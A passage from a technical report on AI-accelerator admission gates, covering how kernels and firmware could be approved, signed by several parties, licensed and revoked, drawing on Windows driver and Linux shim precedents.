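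The extensions take up less than 1% of the chip, and Vaswani and colleagues put the overhead at under 5%. Training the largest of their three image-recognition models took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089, or 3% longer. The overhead was 58% for the smallest model, because most of the extra time was spent setting up and closing the session, which takes about as long for any size of job. That time would be negligible in a training run of days or weeks. The low overhead is encouraging, but the test was incomplete. The prototype used a single accelerator at reduced speed and did not yet compute the final hash of the program, which is the check an approver would care about most.

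In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) call ITX impractical for large real-world models because it rules out running PyTorch interactively, with operations sent to the accelerator one at a time. They put a similar check into the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, without changing the hardware. The firmware first cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory. It then compares the program for each operation, and the order of the operations, with values that the model's owner has authenticated. It decrypts the weights only if everything matches. PyTorch programs work unchanged. The overhead was 0.91% for a language model with 125 million parameters and 0.028% for one with 8 billion.

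This is the closest thing to an admission gate inside an accelerator. The model's owner still decides what counts as correct code, so the firmware would also have to check an approver's signature. Approvers would have to trust Huawei, which signs the firmware, as they would NVIDIA for a similar check on its GPUs.

Like any whole-job approval, this check has to cover arguments and order as well as code. Even then, an attacker might misuse approved code. *WarpGuard* (2026) cites an attack that exploits a flaw in a GPU program to run fragments of its existing code in a new order. A check at loading cannot detect this attack because the code does not change, so approved kernels have to be free of such flaws.

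#### Proving that a hash is on the list

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a tenant could use one to show that its kernel is on the allowlist without revealing which kernel it is. The approver would hash the entries of the list together in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single root hash remained. For a list of a million kernels, about 20 hashes connect any one entry to the root. The tenant would prove that it knows an entry and the hashes that lead from it to the root, without revealing any of them.

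On its own, this proves little, because a tenant could prove that it knows an approved hash and then send a different kernel. The proof would have to show that the encrypted message on the link decrypts to an approved kernel under the key that the GPU holds. The key matters because, at least with AES-GCM, the encryption method NVIDIA uses, someone who chooses two keys can construct a message that decrypts to different contents under each. Proving the whole decryption takes far more computing than the decryption itself.

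That might be acceptable once per kernel, when the program loads, but it would be far too slow to repeat at every launch, so the order and arguments of the launches would remain unchecked. The GPU could make the proof easier by signing a statement about the code it has loaded. But a GPU that did this could just as well compare the hash with the list on its own and report only the result. Ansari counts a related idea, cryptographic proof of training, among the least mature governance mechanisms.

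### Trade secrets and back doors

Developers have good reason to worry about what a gate might reveal. Kernels and matrix sizes show how a model is built, and competitors would pay for that information. Even if the log contains only hashes, anyone with the log and the allowlist can tell which well-known public models a company runs and how often, provided the list includes those models' kernels.

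NVIDIA publicly opposes controls of this kind. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* on the company's blog. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator had demanded documents about an alleged back door in the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export controls. Reber denied that the chip has one.

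Reber argues that a control built into a chip is a single point of failure that hostile actors will try to exploit. The post's main example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. NVIDIA does support monitoring software that customers choose to use and can control.

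This argument is strongest against controls that are secret or that someone can trigger remotely. An admission gate can avoid both problems if buyers know about it and it acts only on published rules. The comparison with the Clipper chip still fits a gate that decrypts all traffic, because it gives an outsider's device access to everyone's secrets. The comparison fits a check inside the accelerator much less well, since no outsider needs a key. But Reber's objection to permanent controls that the user cannot remove applies to every kind of gate. Optional software would avoid that objection, but an operator who wanted to break the rules would switch it off.

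Petrie and Aarne address the worry about secrets by proposing a guarantee processor that would check the work entirely on the device and sign a certificate stating only that the work met the agreed rule. The device's owner would decide whether to show the certificate to anyone. To guard against back doors, the designers could publish the circuit design and the rules, and outsiders could compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. A device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when two of them agree.

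This works well as long as the rules stay the same. If an approver can keep changing them, even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. Each answer can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one design from a million. For example, an approver could learn how many layers a secret model has by changing the limit slightly each day and noting which limits the model passed. The rules should therefore be public and change rarely. Petrie and Aarne would accept an update only if it had been authorised by enough of the stakeholders named in advance, who could include developers.

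A local checker also cannot keep code private if the approver had to read it before signing it. To protect that code, developers would need the trusted compiler described earlier to run at their own data centre.

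## Who would approve kernels and firmware, and how quickly?

An approver would have to sign new kernels and firmware quickly enough for developers to keep working, and withdraw approvals that turned out to be mistakes. No such service is known for data-centre accelerators. Microsoft does a similar job for Windows drivers, volunteers do part of it for Linux boot software, and a US–Canadian programme does it for cryptographic products. All three have had trouble with long waits or old approvals that nobody withdrew. People could probably review firmware, which changes fairly rarely. A frontier AI developer would produce far too many kernels for people to read, so the approver would have to approve compilers and automate most of the rest.

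### From submission to withdrawal

An approval could go through these steps:

1. The developer submits the source code, the finished binary and a build recipe, which names the exact compiler version and options. For a kernel, the developer also proposes limits on its arguments.
2. The approver's server repeats the build and confirms that the result has the same hash. A validator like Honeycomb's then checks which memory the code can reach.
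3. People review whatever the automatic checks cannot settle, such as a firmware change or a kernel that interprets a task list.
4. The approving parties sign a record that contains the binary's hash, the limits and an expiry date.
5. The approver publishes the record in a tamper-evident log. Every entry affects a hash of the whole log, so nobody can later alter or remove an entry unnoticed.
6. The operator downloads the binary, the record and a proof that the record is in the log, and passes them to the gate. The gate refuses any record without this proof, which makes it hard to approve something in secret.
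7. The approval ends on its expiry date, or earlier if the approver withdraws it.

The log needs only hashes, so it doesn't have to expose anyone's code. The log's operator could still show different versions to different people. Whenever a gate requests a new licence, it could report the latest log hash it has received, which would reveal such differences.

The review of shims is a good public example of the early steps. Most PCs use Secure Boot, a form of secure boot that relies mainly on Microsoft's keys. A shim is a small program that Microsoft signs so that a particular version of Linux can start on these PCs. A volunteer team reviews each shim before Microsoft signs it. The application form, *shim review*, includes questions about known flaws and about whether the applicant has given Microsoft the hashes of its old shims for blocking. In its *Reviewer guidelines*, the team asks reviewers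 to confirm that the source code comes from a known place and that the applicant has explained every change to it. The team also warns that build recipes go out of date. A recipe that names only a version of Ubuntu may later use a newer compiler and produce a different binary, so an approver should keep copies of the exact compilers.

These reviews can take months. bstinsonmhk (2024) requested a review of *shim 15.8 for CentOS Stream 10* on 20 November 2024. In January a volunteer repeated the build and got the same hash, but a reviewer then found that the form was out of date and lacked some answers, which the applicant supplied in February. Adam Samalik announced that the signed shim was available in July 2025, almost eight months after the request. The applicant caused part of the delay, but incomplete forms are normal and any approval service has to allow for them.

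### Sharing control among several parties

If one party held the only signing key, it could approve or refuse anything. Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. Their pseudocode computes the update's hash and checks each signature against a stored list of public keys. It ignores signatures from parties not on the list and repeat signatures from the same party, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures.

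Suppose five parties share control of a gate and any three can approve an item, so n = 5 and k = 3. Two hostile or absent parties cannot block an approval, because the other three can sign without them. But those three must then all agree, so each has a veto. Two hostile parties, or a thief with two stolen keys, cannot approve anything alone. Any three parties together can approve anything, including rules aimed at the other two.

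Three parties can also block everything by refusing to sign. In general, blocking takes n − k + 1 parties. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few, because if two of the five refuse, the other three can still sign.

Aarne and Petrie worry that a controlling group could, for example, slow down a type of chip or AI model that one state mainly uses. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, and their basic design requires every approver to sign each change to the rules. This protects the minority but lets the party least worried about a risk decide how strict the rules can be.

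Different decisions can have different thresholds. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for updating the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a permitted range. For five parties, a reasonable arrangement might be:

| Decision | Signatures needed | Parties needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an approval once, for two weeks | 2 | 4 |
| Approve a kernel, compiler or firmware version | 3 | 3 |
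| Extend a licence or make a suspension permanent | 3 | 3 |
| Change the gate's rules | 4 | 2 |
| Replace a party or its key | 4 | 2 |

The low threshold for a suspension lets two parties react quickly to a dangerous flaw, while the time limit prevents them from stopping legitimate work indefinitely. Replacing keys has a high threshold, so if two parties permanently lost theirs, the other three could still approve kernels but could never replace the lost keys. Each party should therefore keep a spare key in a separate place.

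### Licences for chips without an internet connection

A gate can check signatures without an internet connection, but it needs an update before it can reject code whose approval has been withdrawn. The expiring licences described earlier solve most of this problem, because the operator has to load a new one regularly, if necessary from a memory stick, and each new licence can raise the minimum version that the gate accepts.

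Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode for data centre operators who want frequent licences but worry about leaks. The device lets data travel in only one direction, so licences can come in through it but nothing can go out.

The gate also needs a trustworthy measure of time. Petrie and Aarne consider a secure clock or a counter of the chip's working cycles. With a cycle counter, an operator could leave a chip idle to preserve its licence, then use it under the old rules after everyone else had updated. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a possible remedy.

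Petrie and colleagues give the example that a device might have to install an update every three months, and each update could change the interval. Aarne and Petrie suggest about one month for the first firmware versions, which are more likely to have bugs. With three-month licences, a gate that receives no information between renewals could keep admitting a kernel for up to three months after its approval is withdrawn, or about six weeks on average. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but give operators more work.

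#### Refusal as a weapon

Expiry also lets any approver whose signature is essential demand concessions, because every device stops if the approvers can't agree on the next update. Aarne and Petrie describe an especially dangerous case in which a state that has found a way around the rules on its own chips could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign updates.

One proposal is to let a smaller number of approvers extend the current version. But if that number is too small, a few approvers could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. The devices there could not detect that a newer version existed.

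If there are five parties and an extension needs e signatures, then e parties can extend the old rules in secret, and 6 − e parties can stop everyone's chips by refusing to extend them. When e is 1, a single party can secretly extend the rules but stopping the chips takes all five, whereas any one party can stop them when e is 5. When e is 3, either attack takes three parties, which seems the best compromise if both are equally worrying.

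Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and would not sign conflicting versions. The public log would offer similar protection if gates rejected extensions missing from it. The baseline ruleset described earlier would make refusal less harmful, because chips with lapsed licences could still do a limited range of work.

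### Withdrawing an approval

Windows drivers show how hard it is to withdraw approvals. A driver runs with high privileges, so attackers sometimes install a genuine, signed driver with a known flaw and exploit it. Microsoft maintains a blocklist of such drivers and typically updates it once or twice a year, with each major Windows release. It holds off on blocking some drivers because doing so would stop devices or programs from working. Microsoft recommends using allowlists where feasible.

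For a long time, many PCs did not receive the updates. The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for three years* reports that a researcher named Dormann found a blocklist from December 2019 in a fully patched version of Windows 10. Microsoft had published newer lists, but Windows never downloaded them. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's own mistake may have left users at risk of malware attacks*, Microsoft blamed a gap in synchronisation between Windows versions and said it had fixed the problem. A gate with expiring licences would handle this failure better because it would stop instead of silently continuing with an old list.

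Withdrawing approval can also disrupt legitimate work. Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* (2026) reports that after the company blocked a vulnerable driver, backup programs that used it could still create backups but could no longer open them as drives. If an approver suddenly withdrew a common matrix multiplication kernel, many clusters could halt at once. It would usually be better to approve the corrected kernel first, let the gate accept both for a week or so, and then withdraw the old one.

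#### Old shims that PCs still trusted

In February 2026, the security company ESET reported 11 old shims that could defeat Secure Boot. Microsoft had signed them years earlier and had not revoked them. An attacker could copy one to almost any PC that trusted Microsoft's older certificate for other companies' software, even if nobody had installed the product it came from. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, explains that many vendors had made their own versions of the shim and did not update them when researchers found flaws in the original. Microsoft revoked the shims on 9 June, 113 days after ESET's report.

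PCs also have little room for lists of revoked software. ESET cites a single incident in 2020 that added 150 hashes and three certificates, taking up 10 of the 32 kilobytes typically available. Newer shims therefore use version numbers and refuse any program below a minimum version. But the old shims predate this check and don't perform it. An accelerator gate should do the version check itself and not leave it to the software it approves.

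The certificate for these shims expired on 27 June 2026, but Secure Boot ignores expiry dates, so PCs continue to trust anything signed with the old key unless Microsoft revokes it. Expiry dates on approvals would likewise be useful only if the gate enforced them.

#### Replaced and stolen keys

Even a planned change of keys can go badly. Steve (2026), in *Secure Boot and CA Rollover*, writes that people usually start replacing such a certificate halfway through its life. For Microsoft's 15-year certificate, that would have been around the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 and began signing shims with them only in October 2025, eight months before the old certificate expired. By then, some new PCs trusted only the new key, while many older ones trusted only the old one. Linux developers can attach both signatures to one shim, and an approver could likewise sign with both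 keys during a changeover.

A stolen key is more urgent. Under a three-of-five rule, the thief still needs two more signatures, so the approvers have time to remove the key through the next licence. Removing it would also leave some legitimate approvals one signature short. Another party could sign those approvals, or the gate could keep accepting approvals that entered the log before the theft.

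#### A valid signature on the wrong driver

Multiple signatures protect against thieves, but not against a mistake that every signer overlooks. In February 2021, NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card designed to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed. NVIDIA said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware protected the limit. In March, the company released a test driver for developers that removed the limit in some configurations. It confirmed the mistake and withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

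An approver could reduce this risk by signing development versions with a separate key that gates in ordinary use do not accept. If a bad release still got through, raising the minimum version in the next licence would block it.

#### Urgent security patches

A patch for a serious firmware flaw may need approval within hours. The approver could sign it after only the automatic checks, and the approval would expire after two weeks unless people had finished reviewing the patch. An operator might disguise an unwanted change as an urgent patch, so this route should accept only small changes to firmware that the approver has already reviewed. Somebody would need to deliver the patch by hand to offline clusters.

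### How many reviews would a developer need?

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program is an example of what happens when expert reviewers have too much work. The US standards institute NIST and a Canadian agency run it, and cryptographic products need its certificates before US federal agencies can buy them. An accredited laboratory tests each product, and the programme then reviews the results. Lawlor (2025) estimates in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* that the programme had about 15 people for 236 products in September 2025. Testing a simple product took two to four months, but the wait afterwards was 13 to 15 months.

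The queue has since become much shorter. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules in Process List* contained 182 products, of which only 12 were waiting for a review to begin, eight of them for less than a month. The programme shortened the queue partly by reviewing some products less rigorously. In 2024 it gave these products temporary certificates, valid for two years instead of five, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*. Lawlor writes that in late 2025 the programme also planned faster, more focused reviews for some simple software.

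Individual reviews still take months. One company submitted a product on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and NIST's list shows that the programme was still resolving comments on it in November. NIST is also exploring automation, which Kent, Fussell and colleagues describe in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*.

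An accelerator approver would have far more items to review. At about 150 new kernels per model, the company with ten models in the earlier example would need 18,000 signatures a year, or 72 per working day. A frontier developer also tests new model designs. Suppose its researchers start 200 experiments a day that each need 150 new kernels, and that it has 100 AI agents writing kernels, each of which produces a new version every ten minutes. If a person needs half an hour to review a kernel, the workload is as follows:

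| Source of new kernels | Kernels per day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Serving ten models | 72 | 5 |
| 200 research experiments | 30,000 | 1,875 |
| 100 AI agents writing kernels | 14,400 | 900 |

Only the figure of 150 kernels per model is based on measurements. The numbers of experiments and agents are guesses, and many of the kernels would probably be duplicates. But even if the total of about 44,500 were ten times too high, a single developer would still need almost 280 reviewers.

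Automatic review could easily keep up. At the speed of Honeycomb's validator, checking all 44,500 kernels would take less than two minutes. Repeating the builds, at about one second per kernel, would take one machine roughly 12 hours, so a few machines could handle the daily load and keep most waits short. Automatic checks cannot judge a kernel's purpose, but a human reviewer usually couldn't either.

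The development mode described earlier would remove much of this load, because developers would submit only the versions they wanted to use at scale.

Firmware is much easier to approve than kernels, because an approver might receive only a few dozen versions a year. Skilled people could review each one, as outside companies already do for data-centre firmware under the S.A.F.E. programme.

### Approving compilers, companies or exceptions

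An approver can avoid most individual reviews by approving whatever produces the kernels. The options differ in how much the approver has to trust the developer:

| What the approver reviews | Reviews for one frontier developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every kernel | Up to about 11 million a year | Long waits, or reviews that become a formality |
| Compilers | Perhaps a dozen a year | One bug can let many forbidden kernels through |
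| Companies | One, plus regular audits | A company can approve its own forbidden work |
| Exceptions that fail the automatic checks | About 445 a day if 1% fail | Developers may overload the reviewers |

With shims, Microsoft approves a company instead of each of its updates. Each shim contains the Linux developer's own certificate, so once Microsoft has signed the shim, the developer can sign its own updates to the rest of the boot software. *A report from the 2022 Image-Based Linux Summit* (mjg59, 2022) explains that nobody wants to wait a month to release an operating-system kernel update. This arrangement works because Linux developers generally want to protect their users' computers. It is much less suitable where the company that signs the accelerator kernels is also the operator that the gate is supposed to restrain.

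*Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) describes Microsoft's older system for Windows drivers, in which outside certificate authorities issued certificates to driver makers with little assurance about the quality of their code. The makers kept their own private keys, which led to abuse and theft. Microsoft ended the programme in 2021, but Windows still trusted many of the old drivers until April 2026, when the company began to withdraw that trust. For new drivers, Microsoft now checks the maker's identity, scans the code for malware, requires compatibility tests and signs the driver with keys that it keeps itself.

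Microsoft also made an exception list of reputable older drivers, based on two years of data about which drivers people use. To avoid breaking computers, it first runs the new policy in a trial mode, which ends once a Windows 11 PC has run for 100 hours and restarted three times without loading a driver that the policy would block. If the PC loads one, the trial starts again. This works for a PC owner who wants protection, but the operator of an accelerator could stay in trial mode forever by occasionally running a forbidden kernel, so a gate's trial period should end on a fixed date.

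The approver could favour some developers over others, whichever option it chooses. Steve notes that Microsoft's power over which Linux software can start is very unpopular with some people. An approver influenced by one company or government could approve that party's kernels at once and delay a rival's for weeks. If the log recorded the time of each submission and decision, outsiders could detect such delays. Fixed deadlines and identical automatic checks would also make favouritism harder.

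Another safeguard is that the shim team's volunteers come from competing Linux projects, according to the slide *shim-review*. Applicants must also say how they have helped review other people's submissions. AI developers would probably not let competitors read their kernels. For them, a trusted compiler with published rules would be faster and fairer. Human reviewers could then concentrate on compilers, firmware and the few kernels that the automatic checks reject.
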